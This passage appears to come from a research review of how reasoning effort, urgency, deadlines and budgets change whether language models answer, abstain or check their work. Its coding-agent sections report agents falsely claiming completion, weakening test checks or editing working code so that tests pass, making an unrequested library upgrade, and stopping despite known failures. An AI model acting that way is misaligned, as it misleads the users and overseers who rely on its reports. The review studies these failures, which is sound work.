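On FRAMES, thinking increased the number of right answers minus wrong ones for all five models. On SimpleQA, it did so for GPT-5 mini and the two Qwen models but not for Gemini or Claude.

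Qwen3-8B is the clearest case of thinking making a model more cautious. With thinking on, it answered no more SimpleQA questions correctly, but it declined 67% of them instead of 19% and so avoided most of its errors. Gemini answered more often with thinking on, and whether that helped depended on the questions. It answered an additional 46% of the SimpleQA questions, but correct answers made up only about a third of the increase. On FRAMES it answered an additional 44%, and correct answers made up more than three quarters of the increase. Answering more often helps when the model can find the answer by reasoning, but hurts when the answer depends on a fact the model never learned.

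On SimpleQA, a little reasoning cut GPT-5 mini's wrong answers from 82% to 41%, but going from low to high effort raised them again by more than 15 percentage points. Perhaps a short chain of reasoning is enough to show that the model lacks the answer, while a longer one produces arguments for a guess.

### Two definitions of "hallucination rate"

Results like these are harder to compare because researchers use "hallucination rate" for two different measures. Zhao, Hooi and Ng divide the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions. Artificial Analysis, in its factual knowledge benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, divides it by the number of questions the model did not get right. This second version measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined.

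Two definitions of hallucination rate can give opposite results when effort increases. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. At low effort it gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and declines 30. At high effort it gets 60 right and 25 wrong, and declines 15. Wrong answers fall from 30% to 25% of all questions. But they rise from 50% to 62.5% of the questions the model either got wrong or declined, even though the user sees fewer errors and more right answers.

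The second definition can also make a good model look alarming. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, Fable 5 scored 40 points on AA-Omniscience with a hallucination rate of 55%. The benchmark's net score, as Artificial Analysis (2025) defined it at launch, gives one point for a right answer, takes one off for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. If a is the share of right answers, then

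a − 0.55 × (1 − a) = 0.40

so the model got about 61% of the questions right and only 21% wrong. A very low rate isn't necessarily impressive either. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest hallucination rate was 1%, and it belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. It avoided giving a wrong answer to 99% of the questions it couldn't get right, but that says nothing about how many it did get right.

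### Effort and abstention in frontier models

The most direct evidence from a developer is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic asked its models obscure factual questions from three benchmarks, without search, and scored them on right answers minus wrong ones. Extended thinking improved this net score in both small and large models. A setting that encouraged the model to reason for longer produced more right answers but also more wrong ones, and the net score fell. On ECLeKTic, a set of questions in 12 languages, Opus 4.6 got the most right answers with thinking and high effort combined, but a slightly better net score with thinking alone.

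The net score fell, so wrong answers must have increased by more than right ones. If extra effort mainly turned abstentions into answers, fewer than half of those new answers were right. Because the break-even confidence under this scoring is 50%, Opus 4.6 at high effort was answering questions it should have declined. A user who loses nothing from a wrong answer would still be better off with high effort.

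This agrees with Zhao, Hooi and Ng's results on older models. Some thinking usually helps, but more of it can add wrong answers faster than right ones.

Anthropic's later cards compare models instead of effort levels on factual questions, but they show that training also changes how readily a model answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, covers two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic tested the Mythos version on four sets of factual questions, and its net scores were well above those of Claude Opus 4.8 on all four because it got more questions right. Opus 4.8 had improved on its predecessors mainly by declining when uncertain, and it still gave the fewest wrong answers on three of the sets.

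Mythos 5 was also more willing to answer when the prompt lacked something it needed. When a user mentioned an attachment or an earlier conversation that didn't exist, it avoided making things up 82% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic takes this and the factual results as signs that the model is more inclined to attempt an answer. But when Anthropic asked for the exact command to run a tool that the model had never seen, and gave it no way to look the command up, Mythos 5 admitted in every case that it didn't know. A single threshold for every kind of question is therefore too simple a description of when the model answers.

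Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declined even fewer of AA-Omniscience's public questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score of 0.57, on a scale from −1 to 1, was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but within the margin of error. Extra effort had a similar effect on Opus 4.6, but here the change came from a new model.

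AA-Omniscience also scores the same model at different effort levels. Artificial Analysis reported that the benchmark launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and that the best model scored only 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. The current version, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three places, at its three highest effort settings. In the table, wrong answers are accuracy minus net score, and the last column uses Artificial Analysis' definition. The calculated values could be off by a point or more because the published scores are rounded.

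| Effort | Right | Net score | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | 10% | about 57% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% | 9% | about 59% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

For this model, more effort seems to add a few right answers without adding wrong ones, unlike in Opus 4.6. But the differences are small and cover only the highest effort settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the previous model, Fable 5.1, used 11 times as many output tokens at the highest of its five settings as at the lowest, across the main set of benchmarks. Willingness to answer could easily change at lower settings. The scores also don't reflect Fable 5.2 alone, because a safeguard can pass a question to another Claude model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that this happened on 9% of the benchmark's questions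 with Fable 5.

### Questions that the evidence cannot answer

When a model declines a factual question, it is often unclear whether it could have remembered the answer. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, avoided this problem by using questions that can't be answered. They made 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes for models that can interpret video. One scene in each pair shows everything the model needs. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before an object such as a tumbling die comes to rest, or the question makes no sense, for example because it asks about a ball of a colour that isn't in the scene.

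Their score rewards a model only if it can tell the two halves apart:

score = accuracy × max(0, D − F)

Accuracy is measured on the answerable questions. D is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and F is the share of answerable ones it declines. A model scores zero if it declines every question or none of them.

The researchers compared three pairs of models, with one model in each pair using more reasoning than the other. The table shows how often each model declined to answer the unanswerable questions, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one instructing it to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

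| Model | Reasoning | Declined, ordinary prompt | Declined, told to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 34% | 63% |
| | On | 49% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 30% | 86% |
| | Standard | 30% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL | Ordinary version | 38% | 66% |
| | Thinking version | 29% | 74% |

With the ordinary prompt, thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash decline to answer more often and made no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the thinking version of Qwen3-VL declined less often than the non-thinking version. The size of the benefit for Gemini 2.5 Flash is uncertain because the table shows a gain of 15 percentage points, but the researchers' breakdown by question type, which uses their original evaluation, shows gains of only 4 to 13. The Qwen comparison isolates the effect of thinking less well than the other two because it uses two separately trained models rather than one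 model at two settings. Pramono and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how a model learned to reason.

When the thinking version of Qwen answered an unanswerable question, its reasoning often expressed a doubt that its final answer left out. The researchers examined about 100 such cases per model and found this in 24% of Qwen's, the highest share of any model. They also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a smaller Qwen model, and these could tell unanswerable scenes from answerable ones with an AUROC of up to 0.91. The model usually didn't act on this information, declining only 28% of the unanswerable questions.

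The instruction to say "I don't know" had a much larger effect than reasoning did. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 30% to 83%, while the model wrongly declined only 4.2% of answerable ones. It also made the thinking version of Qwen decline more often than the ordinary version, reversing their order. The thinking version's lower rate under the ordinary prompt therefore probably reflects a lower threshold for answering rather than a failure to notice missing evidence.

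## Telling a model that time is short

Pramono and colleagues found that telling models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient changed their answers more than extra reasoning did. Telling a model that time is short might have a similar effect, even though it doesn't change the model's token budget.

### What a model can know about time

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that a model learns from its training text how long tasks take people, and that a prompt can include the current time. Neither reveals how fast the model runs or how long it has been writing. Generating 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a home computer, but the model reads the same text in both cases.

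In Garikaparthi's experiments, four models estimated how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as fixing code or writing a summary. GPT-5's estimates were typically six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times. The estimates of two small open models had no significant relationship with the actual times. GPT-4o did no better when estimating after it had finished. It guessed 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds, but 30 seconds for longer jobs with tools that had taken 10 minutes.

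Models do better at comparing how long two texts took to write, because they can judge by length. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed six models pairs of chatbot replies, told them that one model had written both at the same speed, and asked which had taken longer. The models chose correctly 67% to 92% of the time, and 93% to 100% when the prompt included token counts. The researchers then added timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time. Two small models mostly ignored the timestamps and chose correctly only 13% and 16% of the time, while two reasoning models did so 94% and 99% of the time. This shows that models associate length with time, but not that they can tell how many seconds have passed.

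An agent with tools can look at a clock. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent models to work on each of 222 tasks for the full time requested, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. The models seem to depend on timestamps for this. When Sol estimated how long a finished task had taken, its typical error was a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and other time cues in the record, the error grew to a factor of 5.4.

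Asking Fable to work for only a short time did not reliably make it work quickly. Given the shortest time for each task, it ran over in 79% of its runs. Asked to spend 75 seconds on one hard question, it thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time to pace itself, and it answered after 15 minutes. All three models ran at maximum effort and were asked to use the whole period, so this was not quite a test of deadlines.

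A model that knows the time won't necessarily act on it. *AgentTime* describes a test from *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) that checks whether agents look something up again when their information may be out of date. Agents kept failing even when they had timestamps. A mistaken belief about how much room is left may also matter. In *Lost in Context* (2026), models that gave up on problems as too long overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, while those that attempted the problems underestimated by 19%.

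### "I'm in a big hurry"

Wang, Bai and colleagues also tested how models respond to an impatient user. They gave six open models 2,017 questions, both with an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning and with an added sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now". They ran each condition five times.

On easy questions about everyday science and school mathematics, the urgent sentence shortened replies by about 8% to 11% on average, and each model's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The table shows the results for GPQA, the difficult science questions.

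| Model | Accuracy: ordinary | Urgent | Tokens: ordinary | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 28.1% | 28.3% | 2,900 | 2,851 |
| Qwen-7B | 33.9% | 34.3% | 598 | 551 |
| Llama-70B | 49.0% | 49.3% | 808 | 754 |
| Qwen-72B | 48.2% | 52.1% | 695 | 635 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 33.8% | 38.0% | 5,106 | 5,065 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 59.5% | 62.4% | 6,847 | 6,332 |

The paper reports that five of the six models became more accurate. Measured accuracy rose in all six, but three of the gains were 0.4 points or less. The researchers suggest that urgency leads models to reason more efficiently and avoid needless exploration. That can't easily explain the largest gain, 4.2 points for R1-Distill-Llama, whose responses shortened by less than 1%.

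The urgent sentence would also save little time. At 60 tokens a second, QwQ's average response to a GPQA question would take about 106 seconds with the sentence and 114 without it. Shorter responses might contain fewer checks, but the experiment recorded only accuracy and length.

In a game called BombRush, a model had to find a hidden bomb on a grid of 64 squares before a countdown ran out. Every 500 tokens of reasoning took 5 seconds off the countdown, and the prompt gave the remaining time at each step. Llama-70B and QwQ wrote less per step as time ran out, while Qwen-72B, which was brief from the start, hardly changed. R1-Distill-Llama cut its reasoning sharply after the first move even without a time limit, although it cut more when there was one.

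### Deadlines in a negotiation

A deadline can also change how readily a model commits to a decision. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of a model negotiated salary, vacation days and other job terms. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute.

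In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, negotiated with each other. When the prompt gave the total time only at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When every message also showed the seconds remaining, they reached a deal in 97 of 300. The model could clearly negotiate, because with a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit, at least 98% of negotiations ended in a deal.

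Replacing the countdown with a repeated call to "act with urgency" led to even more deals, although the call didn't include the time left. Telling the model to hurry apparently helped more than telling it exactly how much time was left.

The countdown barely changed how much the model thought, from an average of 65 reasoning tokens per message without it to 67 with it, and the offers were worth about the same. But the share of offers the other side accepted rose from 0.6% to 4.5%. This resembles a lower threshold for answering a question, since the model committed more readily without thinking for longer. However, a deal made just before a deadline can be sensible, unlike a wrong answer.

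In follow-up tests, Sehgal and colleagues told models to work out the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Total time given once | Countdown | Model tracks time itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |

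A model's response to a deadline depends heavily on the model and the wording. Tracking time helped GPT-5.1 more than the countdown did, helped GPT-4.1 less than the countdown did, and did nothing for GPT-5-mini. In the original experiment, the countdown improved results by a statistically significant amount in only five of ten model configurations. Some of the others almost never reached a deal in either condition. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,500 reasoning tokens per message and ran out of time after a few turns.

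### A budget, a placebo and silence

Wang, Bai and colleagues compared urgent prompts with prompts that had no extra sentence, so we can't tell from their results whether the urgency mattered or any added sentence would have had the same effect. Drug trials solve this problem with a placebo. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to prompts in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, testing two open models with three sizes of token budget over 5,835 runs.

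Each model had to repair short Python programs. On each turn, it wrote a complete new version, and a separate program ran hidden tests on that version and reported only how many passed. The model had up to ten turns, with at most 512 tokens per reply. In the main comparison, Qwen3-Coder-30B tried to repair each of 136 programs four times under each of five conditions, or 544 runs per condition. Three of the conditions had an enforced cap of 1,532 tokens, enough to write about two versions.

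The budget sentence gave the model's total token limit and specified that both input and output counted toward it. The placebo sentence, of similar length, described the task as "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations".

| Sentence in the prompt | Cap enforced | Runs that repaired the program | Tokens per run | Tokens per successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
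| Budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Placebo | Yes | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Enforcing the cap without mentioning it lowered the success rate by 20.0 percentage points (95% interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut the tokens per successful repair to about a twelfth. Nearly half of these runs ended because the budget ran out. The cap's true effect on the success rate may be larger, since a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens also stopped a quarter of the runs in the comparison group. Similarly, a 60-second time limit in *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) often prevented coding agents from finishing the cycle of writing, validating and repairing tests.

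Announcing the cap mattered much less. The success rate was 2.8 points lower with the budget sentence than with the placebo (95% interval for the change, −6.2 to +0.7 points), so the announcement may have done slight harm or had no effect. The interval excludes a change of 10 points in either direction, which the researchers had preset as the smallest effect of interest.

The budget sentence raised success by 4.4 points compared with saying nothing, with an interval from 0.7 to 8.1. The placebo, which contained no information about the budget, raised it by 7.2 points, with an interval from 4.0 to 10.5. Without the placebo, the first result could easily have looked like evidence that an agent works better when it knows its budget.

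The same doubt applies to the runs without an enforced cap. The success rate there was 76.5% with a stated budget and 73.5% without one, but Nabi and colleagues had no placebo in those runs. The doubt also applies to the GPQA results for impatient users, where the three noticeable gains were between 2.9 and 4.2 points.

It isn't clear why the placebo helped. Perhaps any extra sentence changes the model's output enough to matter. But the placebo mentioned an evaluation, which could have changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers tried only one wording.

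Announcing the budget did not raise success in the other tests. With a tighter cap of 1,000 tokens, success was 4.2 points lower with the budget sentence than with the placebo (interval 0.2 to 8.1). Showing the remaining budget on every turn gave 58.0% success, compared with 58.7% for a neutral message. Telling the model to plan its work, or warning it that the attempt would end when the budget ran out, did not help either.

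These findings are based on one model of moderate size. The other model, Qwen3-4B, repaired 11.1% of programs without a cap and none with any cap, so its results can't show whether an announcement matters. A stronger model might make better use of the information. The programs were also short, and with a budget for two attempts, the model had little to plan.

The announcement had even less chance to affect checking because a separate program tested every new version, so the model couldn't skip tests to save tokens. A coding agent that decides when to run tests might respond differently to the same announcement.

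### Deadlines in a simulated marketplace

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom to cut corners. The researchers built three simulated markets for second-hand goods, each with 100 agents that bought, sold and haggled for 30 simulated days. They then put the model being tested in control of 20 agents in each market and ran the simulation for another week. They tested five models this way, under both ordinary instructions and deadline pressure.

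The deadline prompt told the agents to complete at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three. It also gave them a $400 debt to pay and a spending limit for each purchase. The agents made 1,921 deals under pressure, compared with 1,457 under ordinary instructions.

Under time pressure, the share of the tested agents' completed purchases that were faulty rose from 14% to 19%. A purchase counted as faulty if it was linked to a seller's false claim or to a seller promising the same item to more than one buyer. These figures leave out purchases that an inspection should have stopped. Nearly all of the faulty purchases under pressure (161 of 170) involved an item promised to more than one buyer. The rise appeared in two of the three markets and fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for testing several outcomes (p = 0.06).

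The sellers committed these faults, and most of them were probably background agents without a deadline. A hurried buyer may have been less careful about whom it dealt with, but even a careful buyer might not have noticed that a seller had promised the same item to someone else. When the tested agents were sellers, they tried to promise one item to several buyers 107 times instead of 71, with increases for all five models. Yet the share of all deals that were completed and involved any failure by a tested agent fell from 27% to 23%.

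The comparison can't isolate the deadline's effect, because the same prompt set sales targets, a debt and a price limit. An agent told to make five deals in a week might promise the same item twice even if it had no sense of urgency. The prompt also told buyers to ask for proof "only when it would change the decision", which is close to an instruction to check less.

None of these studies of hurry, deadlines and budgets asked models how confident they were, and few counted checks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Astra rechecked earlier work in 74 of 158 runs, but that figure combines short and long requests. *BazaarBench* measures checking more directly, because it records attempts to confirm a deal before inspecting the item or before its scheduled delivery. Summed across the five models, there were 188 such attempts under ordinary instructions and 202 under pressure, but the number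 of deals grew faster, so the rate fell from 12.9 to 10.5 per 100 deals. By this measure, agents under pressure did not skip checks more often per deal, although the deadline prompt also reminded them to inspect items.

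## Coding agents that finish early and report success

In the program-repair experiment on announced token budgets, a separate program ran the tests after every attempt. Most coding agents instead decide when to test their work and when to stop, and some have hours to work. If models skip checks because they lack time, agents with hours available would check thoroughly and use most of that time.

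A coding agent starts from a request, such as moving a program to a newer version of its framework. It reads and edits files, runs commands, and reads the output until it decides the work is complete, then writes a short report for the user. It can check its work by running the project's existing tests, writing new ones, or comparing the result with the request point by point. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with an expected value. Passing it shows only that the code does what the test's writer, often the agent itself, expected.

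### Hours left unused

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine frontier models 69 long programming tasks. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 requests on the same code, such as writing an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua language and then updating it release by release to 5.5. The agent had 2 to 4 hours for each request, and a timer showed how much time was left. Hidden tests then graded the result. All the models ran at the highest effort setting available, so the results don't come from a low setting, which can make an agent use its tools less.

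The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps, and 65% of steps failed across all nine models. Few failures came from running out of time, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the models, the median failed step used 24% to 37% of its time and left 77 to 93 minutes unused. The main exceptions were Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro, which used up their time in 39% and 24% of their failed steps.

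To see why agents stopped, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the final messages from 2,157 steps without telling it which steps had passed. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcomings. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. It gave the time budget as a reason in only 3%. In the remaining 19%, it wrote no final report.

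Agents also claimed completion without mentioning a shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed. If the claim counts as a confidence score with two levels, its AUROC is (1 + 0.73 − 0.52) / 2, or about 0.6, which is not much better than chance. How much a claim tells the user depends on the model:

| Model | Share of all steps that failed | Share that failed after a claim of completion |
|---|---|---|
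| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

The two Claude models also disclosed gaps most often, in 68% and 52% of their failed steps. No other model exceeded 37%.

Some of the false claims were nearly true, because a step failed if the code missed a single requirement. About a fifth of the steps asked the agent to make existing code faster, and in 88% of the failures on those steps, the code produced correct output but was no faster than a reference solution. An agent that calls such work complete has made a smaller mistake than one that delivers broken code, but it could have used the remaining time to make the code faster.

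When the same model passed a step in some attempts and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long. The experiment can't show whether failing agents would have succeeded with more time, because nobody made them continue.

### Tests that repeat a misreading

Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that lays out web pages. It passed every public test but sized floats incorrectly, which are page elements that text flows around. Only 2 public tests covered floats, compared with 22 hidden tests.

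If a coding agent misunderstands the request, the tests it writes can repeat the mistake and make faulty code appear correct. For example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a test with a mail command's arguments in the wrong order, then changed the code to match the test, even though its workspace contained the published standard for the command.

Zeng and colleagues found that successful and failed attempts at the same steps differed mainly in what the agent compared its work with. In one case, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how a web application handled two requests. In another attempt, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade. These cases were selected, so they don't show how common the problem is.

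In other cases, the agent saw the error and dismissed it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, got "not a number" where the documentation specified 0. It accepted this because the code from the previous release gave the same result, and it stopped with more than three hours left.

### When a longer limit does help

A very short time limit prevents checking. *Executable but Unfaithful* measured this by having three agents, all using the same DeepSeek model, write tests with limits of 60, 300 and 600 seconds. The tests were for code that depends on something external, such as a payment service. Each agent had to create a stand-in for the service, set its responses, and write checks on how the code called it.

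The table shows average results for Java. The last three columns give F1 scores against validated reference tests.

| Time limit | Tests that ran and passed | Stand-ins | Responses | Checks on calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 10.5% | – | – | – |
| 300 seconds | 81.0% | 83.6 | 68.8 | 62.4 |
| 600 seconds | 92.4% | 84.0 | 61.7 | 58.7 |

On Python, the pass rate rose from 5.5% with a 60-second limit to 91.4% with a 600-second limit. Agents got no credit for unfinished work, which makes the shortest limit look especially bad.

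The extra time did not make the tests more faithful to the reference. The scores for responses and checks were lower at 600 seconds than at 300. This doesn't show that extra time made the work worse, because the scores cover only tests that passed and the longer limit probably added harder cases. Agents also stopped using the extra time. On Java, they averaged 18.4 rounds of work with a 300-second limit and 19.5 with a 600-second limit.

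An agent can use feedback to make a test pass without making the test correct. In one example, the reference test required the code to call a function exactly twice. The agent first wrote a check for one call, which failed. It then changed the check to "at least once", which passed but could no longer detect extra calls.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers planted faults in the Java code. Running its tests helped the DeepSeek model write tests that passed, but not tests that were better at finding faults. Without an agent's tools, the model produced passing tests 44% of the time, and those tests caught 69% of the faults that the reference tests caught. With tools, it produced passing tests 71% to 89% of the time, but they caught only 60% to 71% of those faults.

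### Passing tests and missed errors

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) examined what agents do before they submit their work. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 Python projects and gave them to ten models. The agent received each request in a new conversation and started from the code it had left after the previous one. Hidden tests graded every submission, but the agent never saw the results.

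Time was rarely a constraint here either. Each chain had a two-hour limit for running tools, but no limit on total waiting time or calls to the model. In the ten models' first attempts at all chains, 11 of 2,800 ended because the agent used up its tool time or filled its context window.

The researchers then analysed 55,487 submitted requests from these attempts. The agents had run tests before 97% of them, but a passing run hardly changed the chance of an error. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Since 59% of the failures followed a passing run, the remaining submissions must have failed about 9% of the time.

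A closer look at 600 submissions, half of them failures, gave a similar result. The submissions came from earlier runs of five models, in which one conversation continued through the chain.

| What the agent did | Failed submissions | Correct submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran any tests | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Ran the project's own tests | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Passed its last test run | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Passed, then claimed success | 61.3% | 49.7% |

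By these measures, agents checked wrong work at least as much as correct work, so a passing run was a poor signal that the work was finished. The comparison doesn't show that testing is useless, because agents may test more on difficult requests, where they also make more errors, and they may have fixed other errors before submitting.

Outdated tests can also mislead an agent. In one case, Claude Fable 5 was asked to add a function to a small library. When it ran the project's tests, two failed because they still checked for an output format that had been replaced in an earlier request. The agent changed the working code to make them pass, which broke what it had been asked for in two earlier requests, and reported "All 87 tests pass".

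Some of the errors were visible to the agents. In at least 43 of the 300 failed submissions, the agent's output included the name of a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test still showed it failing.

### Premature claims in real sessions

Unlike benchmarks, recorded sessions with developers include a user who can object to the agent's work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 of these sessions. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes where a developer corrected the agent or complained about its work, and kept 16,118 for which the conversation contained supporting evidence.

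The agent reported inaccurately on its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,600. Most of these reports were premature claims that something worked or was finished. An agent might say it had implemented a feature, and the developer would reply that the feature still failed. In 27.56% of these cases, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, sometimes while claiming to have followed it.

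The 22.58% is a share of the problems developers complained about, so it doesn't measure how often agents make false claims. The logs leave out errors that developers never noticed or quietly fixed, and the calculation leaves out all accurate reports.

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. Part of this growth may come from the shift toward command-line sessions, where inaccurate reports were more common (26.66%) than in code editors (20.36%). The share also rose within each group, but not by a statistically significant amount.

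Agents seldom corrected themselves unprompted. Of the 1,504 problems of all kinds that were visibly resolved, agents fixed 2.99% on their own and 91.49% only after the developer objected.

### A habit of stopping or poor judgment

One explanation for early stopping is that a model trained mostly on quick answers still answers quickly when it has hours. Another is that the model can't tell when the work is complete, but would continue if it detected a mistake.

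The evidence fits poor judgment better than a habit of quick assertion. An agent with that habit should skip checks, but these agents ran tests before nearly every submission. They also worked for a long time by chatbot standards, spending a median of 45 minutes on each step after the first in *Multi-step SWE*. They seem to stop when their tests pass, which happens at about the same point whether or not the tests have missed something.

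Cuadron and Gupta tested judgment more directly by asking the ten models to review finished code. Half of the implementations were correct, and the models were right 53% of the time. Some models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while stricter ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The test was hard because an agent had already considered every wrong implementation good enough to submit, but an agent needs to recognise these errors before it stops.

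Agents could fix some of these errors when told that their work had failed verification. In another experiment, the researchers sent this message after a failed submission, without giving the reason, and allowed one round of repairs. Agents that received the message repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests by the end of the next request, depending on the model, compared with 8% to 30% without it. The agents could have done this work before submitting, so in these cases they apparently had the time and skill but lacked a reason to continue.

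The researchers also sent the message after correct submissions to test the effect of a false alarm. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra resubmitted the same code in only about 1% of cases, and their changes usually didn't break it. A model able to recognize that its code was correct might have left it unchanged, although the message did tell it to fix the code.

In 26% of failed steps in *Multi-step SWE*, the agent named a problem but stopped with time left, so failure to notice unfinished work doesn't explain those stops. The agent may have had a habit of stopping, or it may have judged the problem unimportant or too hard to solve. Lack of skill probably explains some of the failures. Even when Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 which tests had failed, the models repaired fewer than half of their failed requests in one round.

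Training could also produce early stopping without pressure for quick answers. If the reward depends on passing a set of tests, looking for errors that those tests miss doesn't increase it. A false report of success also goes unpenalised if nobody grades the report. Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that current rewards may favour responses that sound complete, while honest reporting is harder to measure. Their session logs can't be used to test this, and the other three studies also used finished models, so none of the four shows how training affected when an agent stops.

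Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by training two copies of an agent, one with a few minutes per programming task and the other with several hours, and then testing both with several hours. If the copy trained with short limits still stopped earlier, even though both were equally good at recognising wrong code, this would be good evidence that stopping early is a habit.

A simpler experiment could use one agent that is already trained. When the agent tries to submit, the experimenter would accept the work in some runs, tell it to keep working without saying whether the work is right in others, and give it an accurate verdict in the rest. If the agent fixed nearly as many errors after the neutral instruction as after the verdict, it had mainly stopped too soon. If only the verdict helped, the agent mainly needed a better way to tell whether its work was right.

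Asking the agent, just before it submits, for the probability that its work will pass the hidden tests would also help. If it gives 95% and the work fails, it misjudged the work, whereas an agent that gives 50% and submits with an hour left has stopped early despite its own low estimate.

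## Fast and slow modes in consumer products

Most chatbot users wait only seconds for an answer. In August 2026, ChatGPT had 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The update's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), explains that OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in the product because the vast majority of use happens there. But the company tests for dangerous capabilities at maximum effort, to find the limits of what the models can do. If fast modes make a model more assertive, far more people will notice than if slow modes do.

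### From two models to a slider

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ChatGPT combined a fast model, gpt-5-main, with a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. A program called a router picked one of them for each message. OpenAI kept training the router on data from real use, including when users switched models themselves, how often they preferred a response, and whether responses were correct.

In GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the fast model, Instant, could decide to think longer about a hard prompt (TestingCatalog, 2025). An Auto option still chose between Instant and Thinking for users who preferred not to, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 with thinking modes for smarter, warmer, candid, quirky chat*.

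A model labelled "Instant" may therefore still reason before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) notes that the company ran this model at low reasoning effort in ChatGPT. It was a separate model from GPT-5.5 Thinking, and scored lower than Thinking on cybersecurity tests even at "xhigh" effort. A user who switched from Instant to Thinking changed the model's weights as well as the amount of reasoning.

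In June 2026, paying ChatGPT users got a menu of six options, from Instant to Pro Extended. *OpenAI Introduces Enhanced Model Picker for ChatGPT* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a move away from the simpler selection used since mid-2025. The August update replaced GPT-5.5 Instant and added a slider. Plus and Pro subscribers then got both instant and slower answers from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Free users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a "Think" button for harder questions.

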